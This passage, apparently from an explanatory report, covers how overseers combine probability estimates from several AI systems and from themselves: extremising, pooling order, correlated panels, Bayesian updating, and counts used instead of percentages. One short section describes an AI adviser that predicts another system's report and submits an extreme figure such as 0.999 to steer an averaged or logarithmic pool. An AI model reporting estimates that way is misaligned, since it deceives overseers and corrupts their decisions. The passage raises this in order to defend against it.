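| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Consistent with this explanation, medians needed less extremising than means, and forecasts from people who thought they knew more needed less than forecasts from those who thought they knew little. But Baron and colleagues chose each exponent using the same questions they scored it on, so the improvement on new questions would probably be smaller.

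They also report that pooling first and extremising afterwards works better. Suppose three systems give 0.80, 0.80 and 0.30. Averaging and then extremising with a = 2 gives 0.75, but extremising each estimate first and then averaging gives 0.68, because extremising also pushes the 0.30 closer to 0.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a related method that works with log-odds. They pooled the forecasts of over 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Their formula, which has a single adjustable parameter, beat several widely used pooling rules.

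These exponents should not be applied directly to AI systems. The forecasters were people who had often seen different information, whereas AI systems may have similar training and read the same files. The more training and information the systems share, the closer the right exponent is to 1. Baron and colleagues also found cases in which the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme. A panel of overconfident AI systems would also need an exponent below 1, and extremising its average with a = 2.43 would make it worse. It is safest to choose the exponent using the systems' own past estimates on similar claims.

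The formula also assumes a prior probability of 0.50. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes a more precise version, which pushes the average away from the actual prior. When 90% of updates are safe, this version combines two independent estimates of 0.70 that an update is safe into 0.38, while the standard formula gives 0.845.

### Pooling before or after joining the subclaims

When several AI systems assess the same argument, the overseer has to pool the systems' estimates and combine the probabilities of the subclaims, and the order of these steps can change the answer. Suppose a conclusion requires two independent subclaims to be true. One system gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Averaging the estimates for each subclaim and then multiplying the averages gives the conclusion a probability of 0.49, while multiplying each system's estimates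 first and then averaging the products gives 0.45.

| Method | Calculation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Join within each system, then average | (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 | 0.45 |
| Average each subclaim, then join | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Pool each subclaim logarithmically, then join | 0.75 × 0.75 | 0.56 |

The choice between 0.45 and 0.49 depends on why the systems disagree. If one of them is right about both subclaims and the overseer cannot tell which, 0.45 is correct, because the conclusion has that probability whichever system is right. If whether a system is right about one subclaim has no bearing on whether it is right about the other, there are four equally likely combinations. They give the conclusion probabilities of 0.45, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.45, which average 0.49.

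The difference reverses when one system gives higher probabilities to both subclaims. If one system gives each subclaim 0.9 and the other gives each 0.5, averaging their conclusions gives 0.53, while averaging the subclaims first still gives 0.49.

Extremising makes the order of pooling and joining matter much more. Suppose both systems give 0.70 to each of the two subclaims, all their evidence is separate, and each subclaim started at 0.50. Pooling first, with a = 2, raises each subclaim to 0.845 and gives the conclusion 0.845 × 0.845, or 0.71. Joining first gives 0.49 for each system's conclusion, which extremising then lowers to 0.48. An overseer with a threshold of 0.70 would approve the conclusion after pooling first but reject it after joining first.

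The figure of 0.71 is correct. Two independent subclaims that each start at 0.50 give a conclusion that starts at 0.25, so an estimate of 0.49 is evidence for the conclusion. The standard formula wrongly treats it as weak evidence against the conclusion because it is below 0.50. If the systems have assessed the same subclaims, the overseer should therefore extremise the estimates for each subclaim first, then combine the results into a probability for the conclusion. If each system has divided the argument differently, the overseer can pool only their estimates of the conclusion, and needs a sensible starting probability for it.

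### How people combine two forecasts

People tend to average forecasts given as numbers but "count" those given in words, so two verbal forecasts can leave them more certain than either adviser. *Combining Probability Forecasts* found this tendency for probabilities above and below 50%, for hypothetical and real events, and whether people saw the forecasts together or one after the other. It also carried over into decisions that consumers made using the forecasts.

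This is only a tendency, and in one of the studies most people who read verbal forecasts did not give a higher forecast than the advisers. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Gaertig works, two financial advisers in that study both called a rise in a share price "rather likely", which was 7 on the participants' ten-point scale. Just over 29% of participants who read those words gave a forecast of 8 or more, compared with a little over 10% of those who saw numbers.

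Counting makes sense only if the advisers have separate evidence, but earlier research had generally found that people take little notice of whether they do. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl made it unusually obvious whether the evidence was separate. Participants estimated a tennis pair's chances of winning a doubles match after hearing from two scouts. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different player. Participants knew that the organisers had paired the players at random, so one player's skill gave no clue to the other's.

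In a study with 241 people, two scouts always gave the same forecast, such as 70%. After hearing the second scout, participants moved further towards certainty by an average of 0.38 points on a nine-point scale when the scouts had separate evidence, and by 0.22 points when they had the same evidence. This difference was about the same whether the scouts used words or numbers. A second study, in which the scouts disagreed slightly, gave similar results (0.36 and 0.22).

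People can therefore take account of independence when it is plain, but they did so only weakly. The average movement was more than half as large when the scouts had watched the same players, which gave participants little reason to move. In the first study, participants changed their estimates in only 43% of cases. Going from 0.70 to 0.845 covers about 14% of the probability scale, whereas a move of 0.38 points covers about 5% of the scale from 1 to 9. This comparison is rough because the 1-to-9 scale ran from "terrible chance" to "excellent chance" and did not measure probabilities. In both studies, the effect of separate evidence on the size of the change was unclear for forecasts below 50%. An overseer seldom gets such a clear description of what each AI system has seen, and may respond even less.

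Wording can push people in the wrong direction. In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre distinguish phrases that point towards an event happening, such as "there is a chance", from those that point towards it not happening, such as "it is not completely certain". They asked 597 people to rate from 1 to 10 how likely a share price was to rise, once after one analyst's forecast and again after a second analyst said exactly the same thing.

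| Forecast from both analysts | Usual meaning of the phrase | Rating after one | Rating after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rather likely" | 68% | 7.03 | 8.04 |
| "A chance" | 42% | 5.91 | 6.77 |
| "Not completely certain" | 52% | 5.49 | 4.97 |
| "Rather unlikely" | 27% | 4.15 | 3.49 |
| 60–70% | | 6.71 | 7.21 |
| 30–40% | | 4.77 | 5.32 |

People took "a chance" to mean a lower probability than "not completely certain". But hearing "a chance" twice raised their ratings, and hearing "not completely certain" twice lowered them. An overseer who reads two AI reports that there is "a chance" of a security hole may therefore become more worried than one who reads two reports that a hole is "not completely certain", even if the systems meant the same probability.

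The finding that people average numerical forecasts needs qualifying, because a second identical forecast raised ratings by about half a point. Ratings rose even when both forecasts were 30–40%, though a second forecast in that range should have lowered them if it changed them at all. For example, from a starting probability of 0.50, two independent estimates of 0.35 combine to give 0.22.

The order of the forecasts had a larger effect. In another study, one analyst gave 30–40% and the other 60–70%. Participants' average rating after hearing both was 6.13 when the higher forecast came second and 4.70 when the lower one did. Teigen and colleagues suggest that people may have read the change from one forecast to the next as a trend. An overseer who reads AI estimates one at a time could make the same mistake, even though the order contains no information about the claim.

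Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, examined how much weight people give to two AI sources at once. In their experiment, 69 people played a city manager who forecasts quantities, such as the number of applications for a grant. Participants made a forecast, saw recommendations from an "enterprise AI" (the city's own system) and a "personal AI" (an outside assistant), and then revised their forecast. The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance instead of using a live AI system.

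In the rounds with both sources, people's final forecasts fitted a weighted average, with weights of 0.35 on their own forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI's and 0.28 on the personal AI's. The forecasts were amounts between 0 and 1,000, not probabilities, and the researchers fitted only weights that add up to 1. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would settle on a probability more extreme than two AI estimates that agree. If people used the same weights for probabilities, someone who began at 0.50 and saw two estimates of 0.70 would end at 0.63, which is too low even if the two systems shared all their evidence.

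Averaging also gives a system a way to steer the result. Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically that an adviser who can predict the other source's recommendation does best to shift its own in the opposite direction. For example, an AI system that predicts a second system will report 0.60 can bring an equal-weight average to almost exactly 0.80 by reporting 0.999. A logarithmic pool is even easier to manipulate, since the same report moves it to 0.97. With three or more systems, the median offers some protection, because one dishonest estimate can move it no further than the neighbouring honest ones.

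### Panels of AI advisers and their shared errors

Adding more systems can make a majority more reliable, but it also makes disagreement more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) studies this using formulas and simulations of advisers who each answer yes or no. It does not test real AI systems.

Suppose 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but all 20 are right in only 12% of cases, and exactly 19 are right in 27%. In the remaining 61%, at least two advisers are on each side. An overseer who treats every such split as a warning would distrust the panel most of the time, even though its majority is almost always right.

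Sasahara and colleagues show that whenever each adviser's accuracy is below 0.8, splits become more common than correct majorities in large enough panels. At an accuracy of 0.7, this first happens with 14 advisers, and at 0.6 with six. Sasahara and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba in which a single dissenting AI adviser made people less inclined to conform, while wider disagreement confused them.

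The size of the majority does contain information, so an overseer is right to be less confident after a narrow vote. With 14 advisers at an accuracy of 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 7/3 and each "no" divides them by the same amount, so six votes on each side cancel. If yes and no were equally likely at the start, the two remaining votes give the majority's answer a probability of 0.845, the same as two agreeing systems at 0.70 did.

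All these figures are for advisers whose errors are independent. Sasahara and colleagues also simulated panels in which a common random factor influenced every adviser. The table shows the results for 14 advisers with an accuracy of 0.7.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel looks split | 95% | 82.5% | 63% |
| All 14 advisers are wrong | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 66 |
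| Independent advisers who would split as often | 14 | 9.4 | 6.6 |

Shared errors made the advisers agree more often and made their unanimous verdicts much less reliable. An overseer who sees only the votes cannot tell whether 14 advisers who agree are all correct or all wrong.

Differences in difficulty between questions can similarly mislead an overseer. Suppose the advisers have an accuracy of 0.89 on half of the questions and 0.51 on the other half, for an average of 0.70. With 14 independent advisers, the majority is then right about 76% of the time, rather than the 93.8% expected if their accuracy were 0.70 on every question, because extra votes hardly help on the hard questions. An overseer can therefore infer little from an average benchmark score about how reliable a panel will be on one difficult claim.

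Sasahara and colleagues propose that an overseer record how often a panel's members disagree over many questions and compare this with the rate expected from independent advisers of the same accuracy. Too little disagreement suggests shared errors. But easy questions and differences in the advisers' accuracy can also reduce disagreement, so the overseer has to allow for both. No one has yet tested the method on real panels.

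Real AI panels may contain much less independent information than you would expect from their size. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit by Kohli, which found that nine leading AI models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes. If nine systems each gave a claim a probability of 0.70 and their evidence were independent, the pooled probability would be 0.9995. If the nine estimates were worth only two independent ones, it would be 0.845.

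Asking one model the same question many times carries a similar risk. The answers can be independent draws from the model, so a majority vote removes the random variation between them. But if the model gets a particular question wrong more often than right, every additional answer makes the majority more likely to be wrong. An overseer can't detect this from how the votes split, because a model that is right 30% of the time produces the same splits, equally often, as one that is right 70% of the time.

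## Updating one's own judgement on an AI's estimate

An overseer usually has some opinion about a claim before seeing an AI system's estimate, even if it is only a sense of how often such claims are true. Suppose 1% of software updates are faulty, and an AI system flags 90% of the faulty updates and 9% of the sound ones. An update it flags has only about a 9% chance of being faulty.

Of 10,000 updates, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound. The system flags 90 of the faulty updates and 891 of the sound ones, so only 90 of the 981 flagged updates are faulty.

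### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

A flag is ten times as probable for a faulty update as for a sound one (0.90 / 0.09), so its likelihood ratio is 10. A flag therefore raises the odds of a fault from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9.2%. If there is no flag, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.91, or about 0.11, and the probability of a fault falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

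If the overseer finds a separate warning sign of the same strength, the odds rise tenfold again, to 100 to 99, and a fault becomes slightly more likely than not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with a very rare disease. The doctor's and the AI system's evidence may each be too weak to justify treatment alone, but strong enough together.

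When the system reports a probability instead of a flag, the overseer needs to know which base rate it used. If 1% of updates are faulty and the system uses that rate, it will report 0.09 for the flagged update. An overseer who then applies the base rate again will arrive at 0.001. A system that uses a base rate of 50% will report 0.91 on the same evidence, and an overseer who accepts that figure will overestimate the probability by a factor of ten. The overseer can recover the likelihood ratio, which is 10 in both cases, by dividing the reported odds by the system's prior odds.

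### Too much and too little

People make two opposite errors in such problems. In base-rate neglect, they give too little weight to how common something was to begin with, so they might put the probability of a fault near 90%. In conservatism, they change their estimates too little in response to new evidence. Bordalo points out in *How People Use Statistics* that both errors occur even when people have all the necessary numbers, and that the errors change from one version of a problem to the next.

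In a 2019 review, the economist Daniel Benjamin concluded that people infer too little from evidence far more often than too much. But *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people infer too much when the evidence is weak and too little when it is strong. Benjamin's review listed over 500 experimental conditions with simple two-way signals, and in all of them the signal was right at least 60% of the time.

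Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. Each problem had two equally likely answers, so after one signal the correct probability was the signal's reliability. People updated too much on signals that were right less than 60% of the time and too little on those that were right more than about two-thirds of the time. They treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. In the curve the researchers fitted to the responses, the perceived log-odds are 0.88 times the true log-odds raised to the power 0.76.

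| Reliability of the signal (correct answer) | Answer on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 |

Augenblick and colleagues think that people have only a vague sense of how strong a signal is, so they judge its strength to be closer to average than it is. Consistent with this, participants with lower scores on a reasoning test overreacted more to weak signals and underreacted more to strong ones, and participants made smaller errors as they gained experience. When participants could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

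The researchers also looked for the pattern in a sports-betting market and in the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct probabilities there, so they relied on a property of Bayes' rule. If someone updates correctly, the squared changes in their probability p add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. For claims that start at 0.50 and end in certainty, that fall is 0.25. If someone swings from 0.50 to 0.80 and back twice before learning that the claim is true, their squared changes add up to 4 × 0.30² + 0.50² = 0.61. An average that high over many claims would show over-reaction, though a single case would not.

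Market probabilities moved too much long before the outcome, when most news is weak, and too little shortly before it. Prices also reflect attitudes to risk, so they are an imperfect guide to beliefs. Still, overseers could run the same check on a record of their own estimates to see whether a stream of minor AI comments was swaying them too much.

### Grether's weights

The laboratory problems started at 50%, where there is no base rate to neglect. With a flagged update, an overseer can make both errors at once. In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a version of Bayes' rule that has a separate weight for each:

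log-odds after = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log-odds before.

Bayes' rule is the case where b and d are both 1. A value of b below 1 represents conservatism, and a value of d below 1 represents base-rate neglect.

| Weight on the flag (b) | Weight on the base rate (d) | Judged probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 24% |

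In the last row the person halves both weights and still overestimates the risk, because the base rate is stronger evidence against a fault than the flag is for one.

When evidence arrives in pieces, base-rate neglect also keeps an overseer from becoming certain enough and lets contrary evidence move them too far, because each conclusion is the starting point for the next update. Suppose an overseer reads a series of independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, but gives their existing opinion a weight of only 0.8 each time. Ten reports should take them from even odds to 1,024 to 1, but their odds can never exceed 32 to 1, a probability of 0.97, however many they read. At that limit, one equally strong contrary report would lower their probability to 0.89, when it should lower it only to 0.94.

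### Evidence the overseer already has

Multiplying the odds double counts any evidence that the overseer shares with the AI system. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, derive a rule that allows for this. They picture evidence as many small, equally informative pieces, of which the person has seen some and the AI system has seen some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the system's pieces that the person already has. If both have the same amount of evidence and the claim started at 0.50, then

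combined log-odds = (own log-odds + AI's log-odds) / (1 + λ).

The table applies this to an overseer who thinks a claim has a probability of 0.70 and an AI system that gives it 0.80.

| Overlap (λ) | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.903 |
| 0.25 | 0.857 |
| 0.5 | 0.816 |
| 0.75 | 0.782 |
| 1 | 0.753 |

With half the evidence in common, the overseer's own opinion raises the system's 0.80 by less than two percentage points. With three-quarters in common, the combined estimate falls below 0.80, because the overseer saw nearly the same evidence and reached a lower figure, which suggests that the remaining evidence was less favourable. If all the evidence is shared, the two should have agreed in the first place, and the rule averages their log-odds.

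This rule gives a slightly less extreme result than counting the shared evidence once. Two estimates of 0.70 with half their evidence in common combine to 0.76 here, compared with 0.78 in the earlier pooling example. In that example, exactly half of each system's log-odds came from the shared report. Here the overseer knows how much evidence is shared but not whether it is favourable. A favourable shared piece raises both estimates, so two high estimates are a sign that the shared pieces were unusually favourable.

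The weights change if one side knows more. Suppose an AI system has 20 pieces of evidence and the overseer has 10, all of them among the system's 20. The overseer should then give all the weight to the system's estimate. In the reverse case, the overseer should ignore the system's estimate. Both conclusions depend on each side having interpreted its evidence correctly. An overseer who suspects that the system has misread a report has reason to give their own reading some weight.

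### Radiologists and an AI's reading of the same X-ray

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists combine their own judgement with an AI system's. Every case included a chest X-ray. The radiologists also received the patient's clinical history, the AI system's probabilities, both or neither. They gave a probability for each possible abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

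The AI system was CheXpert, a 2019 image model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. The radiologists knew that it used only the image, and they had studied 50 examples of its output. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues counted an abnormality as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 0.50. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists.

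CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its estimates and theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI estimates, they ended up 18% closer to them on average, but their accuracy did not improve. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

Although the AI estimates brought no gain on average, they helped when the system was confident that an abnormality was absent and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the system was unsure and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information could not make someone who used Bayes' rule correctly worse off on average in any of these groups.

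Agarwal and colleagues fitted Grether's rule to cases that the same radiologist judged both with and without the AI estimate. Some radiologists judged the same patient again after at least two weeks, and others judged first without the estimate and then with it. The fitted weights were 0.26 on the AI system's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own opinion. With a starting probability of 0.50, a person with these weights who first estimated 0.70 and then saw an AI estimate of 0.80 would move only to 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI system's evidence "automation neglect".

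Agarwal and colleagues also compared versions of the rule in which radiologists did or did not allow for the evidence they shared with the AI system. The version in which radiologists treated the AI system's estimate as independent of their own judgement fitted the data much better. This second error is correlation neglect, which the paper calls signal dependence neglect.

Automation neglect alone cannot explain the harm. A person who only underweights the AI system moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any change they make to a decision is correct given all the evidence. Correlation neglect can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and estimates the probability at 0.60, and the AI system gives 0.30.

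Taken alone, an AI estimate of 0.30 is evidence for the abnormality, because it is three times the base rate. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight will raise their probability from 0.60 to 0.85. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and is lower than the radiologist's. If the two are equally capable and share 80% of their evidence, the correct probability is 0.50. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist goes up to 0.67. In the experiment also, when the AI estimate was between 0.20 and 0.60, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it, although correct updating would have lowered them.

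Agarwal and colleagues sorted the judgements by the effect that correlation neglect should have.

| If the radiologist treats the AI estimate as independent | Share of judgements | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| They move the right way, but no further than they should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| They move the right way, but further than they should | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| They move the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

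The three changes almost cancel when weighted by their shares, which matches the lack of an average gain. This is good evidence for correlation neglect, though Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis. The weights also varied between people, and 48% of the radiologists did better with AI estimates than without.

The radiologists were in a similar position to an overseer who has read the same files as an AI system. They were less like an overseer who receives an argument, because CheXpert gave them a number without reasons.

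### When the AI only says yes or no

Grether's rule may describe people less well when the AI system gives a verdict without a probability. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw a message that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

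The AI system was right 76% of the time, and the participants' first estimates were right 62% of the time. With the system's help, the participants' accuracy rose to 66%. They left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged.

The "over 21" message was 2.75 times as likely for people over 21 as for people under 21, and the "under 21" message was 4 times as likely for people under 21. The table compares participants' average responses with what Bayes' rule would give if the message were independent of their own impression.

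| First estimate (over 21) | Message | Average revised estimate | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Over | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| About 0.45 | Over | About 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | Over | About 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 0.976 | Under | 0.78 | 0.91 |

People moved furthest when the message contradicted a confident opinion, which is where Bayes' rule calls for a small change. When the message agreed with them, they hardly moved. Participants and the system had looked at the same face, so the correct changes are probably smaller than the table suggests. The large moves away from near-certainty may also have been sensible, because participants often gave estimates close to 0 or 1, far more confident than their record justified.

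Kovach and colleagues compared three rules for how people update their estimates. Grether's rule accounted for 42% of the variation in responses that any rule could predict, and the other two, both non-Bayesian, accounted for over 90%. In the simpler of these two, people who already think the recommended answer is at least 50% likely keep their estimate, and everyone else moves part of the way to 50%. The best fit was 56% of the way, so someone at 10% who reads "more likely over 21" moves to about 32%. This rule has one adjustable number, while the version of Grether's rule they tested has three. However, Grether's rule still described about a third of participants better than a more flexible version of the simpler rule did.

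Ignoring an AI system's agreement can lead to a large error when an argument has several steps. Suppose an overseer gives each of three independent subclaims a probability of 0.70, and an AI system as informative as this one independently endorses all three. The overseer should raise the probability of each subclaim to 0.87, and that of the conclusion from 0.34 to 0.65.

People may respond differently to an AI system that reports a probability. Under the non-Bayesian rules, a person's updated estimate would then be a weighted average of their original estimate and the system's. As in pooling, this average can be too low when the person and the system have separate evidence.

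### A quarter of the weight

Kong and colleagues applied their rule to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Kong and colleagues analysed the 315 workers whose answers they could match and who had received a definite recommendation.

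AI help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, but workers gave the AI system's evidence only 0.285 of the weight they should have.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated worker with corrected trust | 87.7% | 78.1% |
| Estimated overlap (λ) | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The simulation intervened only when the worker's first answer differed from the AI system's, and it picked whichever was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the system's record on that question. This improved results with GPT-4o but slightly worsened them with Llama. Kong and colleagues suggest that workers could read Llama's reasoning and reject some of its bad answers, which the simulation could not do.

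The figure of 0.285 probably overstates the workers' error. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI system's evidence by having it answer each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. Workers saw only one answer and did not know how often the system had been right. Even a rational person would respond less strongly to the system's answer if they could not tell the questions it nearly always gets right from those it often gets wrong.

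The relative weights in the two studies are nevertheless similar. Radiologists gave the AI system's evidence about 30% of the weight they gave their own opinion (0.26 / 0.88). Differences in how much the human's and the AI's information overlapped may explain much of why the ChatBench workers gained so much more. The radiologists' and CheXpert's assessments were based on the same image, whereas the workers and the AI models seem to have had different knowledge. The workers were also less accurate to begin with, so they had more to gain.

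Overlap also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to nearly zero in moral reasoning. Amin and colleagues argued that a more capable system need not have less overlap with a person. If a person knows 30% of the relevant facts and a system learns facts at random, about 30% of what the system learns will be familiar to that person, however much it learns. The difference between GPT-4o and Llama suggests that real systems do not learn at random, so an overseer has to estimate the overlap for each system and subject.

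### Learning how reliable the system is

The likelihood ratio of an AI system's estimate depends on how reliable the system is. Telling people how reliable it is may not be enough to change how they update. Kovach and colleagues told half their participants that the system was right about 76% of the time, and repeated its success rates for each age group with every message. These participants updated in much the same way as those who received no such information. When asked afterwards how often the system had been right, the informed participants said 68% on average and the others said 67%.

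People do not reliably learn from experience either. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 7,200 trials, participants found out whether the system had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. They did not change their estimate in 67.3% of trials.

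The researchers compared these changes with a Bayesian benchmark, which treats a person's initial opinion as equivalent to a number of past trials. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 0.70 and holds it as firmly as if they had seen the system succeed in 7 out of 10 trials. One more success should raise their estimate to 8/11, or 0.73, while a failure instead should lower it to 7/11, or 0.64.

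Overall, participants' changes were about half as large as the benchmark's (a slope of 0.494). Among the estimates that did change, the slope was 0.949, close to the correct value of 1. This does not prove that people learn correctly whenever they learn, because leaving out the unchanged estimates favours large changes. Some participants may also have shifted their opinions slightly without changing their estimates. The correct change after a success is only three percentage points in the example, and many people would not bother to move a slider for so small a change.

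But rounding probably isn't the whole explanation. People who never changed an estimate in 30 trials received feedback as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by 0.295 on average, compared with 0.211 for the others.

Learning is harder still when faults are rare. At a 1% fault rate, only about ten of 1,000 updates are faulty. A system that catches 90% of faults would flag about nine of them, and one that catches 70% would flag about seven, so the overseer could not confidently tell the two systems apart. An overseer who rejects every flagged update without investigating will also never learn how many flags were false alarms. The overseer could measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate much faster on a test set with known faults.

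### Errors that offset each other

Underweighting an AI system and double counting its evidence shift an overseer's estimate in opposite directions, so one error can partly hide the other. With the earlier estimates of 0.70 and 0.80, an overseer could make both errors by giving the system a quarter of the proper weight and ignoring any overlap in the evidence.

| | No overlap | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
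| Neither error corrected | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Only the trust corrected | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only the overlap corrected | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Both corrected (right answer) | 0.90 | 0.76 |

With 90% overlap, the overseer who makes both errors is almost exactly right, because the errors nearly cancel. If the threshold for approval is 0.80, training this overseer only to trust the AI system fully would lead them to approve a claim they should reject. Training them only to allow for overlap would make them too pessimistic. With no overlap, training them to trust the AI system fully would correct their estimate.

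Kong and colleagues show when double counting makes a person less accurate with an AI system than without it. If the person ignores overlap completely, this can happen only when the overlap, λ, is greater than 1 minus half the weight they give the system. That threshold is 0.5 at full weight and about 0.86 at a weight of 0.285. Even above the threshold, the person loses accuracy only if the system is weak relative to them, because a stronger system adds enough new evidence to make up for the double counting.

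The loss from double counting can be small if the overseer only has to answer yes or no. Suppose a person is right 76.0% of the time alone and consults a system with half as much evidence, 90% of which the person already has. By Kong and colleagues' formula, fully trusting the system lowers the person's accuracy to 75.3%, while a quarter of that trust raises it to 76.1%. Double counting mostly makes people too confident in the answer they already favoured. This overconfidence matters more when an overseer has to compare a probability with a threshold or multiply it by others.

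Kong and colleagues could rule out that the ChatBench workers ignored overlap completely, but they could not determine how much the workers allowed for it. Because that dataset had so little overlap, the workers' low trust in GPT-4o had little double counting to offset, and more trust would have helped. The radiologists shared far more evidence with their AI system. In the example of the shadow on the X-ray, raising their trust without correcting the double counting would have moved their estimate from 0.67 to 0.85, further from the correct 0.50. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid both errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI help or to the AI system alone.

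## Choosing the display and deciding who does the arithmetic

Overseers could in principle learn to combine probabilities correctly, but most people still averaged them after a short tutorial. Correcting one error in updating can also expose another that the first had masked. The alternatives to training are to change what the overseer sees or to let a computer do the arithmetic.

### Counts instead of percentages

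A change of display can reduce base-rate neglect. An overseer given percentages must calculate (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) to find that the flagged update has only a 9% chance of being faulty. A display could instead present the same facts in counts: of 1,000 updates, 10 are faulty, and the system flags 9 of those and about 89 of the sound ones. So 9 of the 98 flagged updates are faulty.

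Such counts are called natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* credits the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage with showing that natural frequencies make people much more accurate. All the counts come from one group of 1,000, so they already include the base rate. A display of "90 of 100 faulty updates and 9 of 100 sound ones" would look similar, but the overseer would have to add the base rate separately.

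*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined twenty years of experiments. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, on average, 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies. Most people still failed with natural frequencies, and Weber and colleagues found that many participants turned them back into probabilities and then struggled with the calculation.

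A newer test with prenatal screening results found a similar effect. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* reports that almost nobody interpreted the results correctly from percentages, while almost 30% did so from counts. Yet people rated the two versions about equally useful, so asking overseers which display they prefer may not reveal which one they understand.

Training adds to the effect. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study in which 21% of 160 gynaecologists could use percentages to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. After they learned to translate percentages into counts, 87% could. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an editorial on a collection of studies, describes a test by Mandel in which brief training with tree diagrams of counts made intelligence analysts' estimates more coherent.

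It is less clear who benefits most. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that, among 342 students, counts mainly helped those already good with numbers. But the editorial describes a study in which grids with one symbol per case helped medical patients with poor number skills the most. A picture may therefore be the safer choice for overseers whose number skills vary. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people who could move around cards showing the facts of a problem also reasoned better without training, even when the cards gave probabilities.

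Counts also work for more complicated updates. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) extended the method to problems with several pieces of evidence or more than two hypotheses. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* points out that research on pairs of events has mostly tested updating, so we have less evidence about conjunctions.

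The main drawback of showing counts is that someone has to know the base rate. Software that can produce the counts could display "9%" instead. The counts are still worth showing, because they let the overseer see where the 9% comes from and notice if the assumed fault rate is wrong.

### Keeping the subclaims in view

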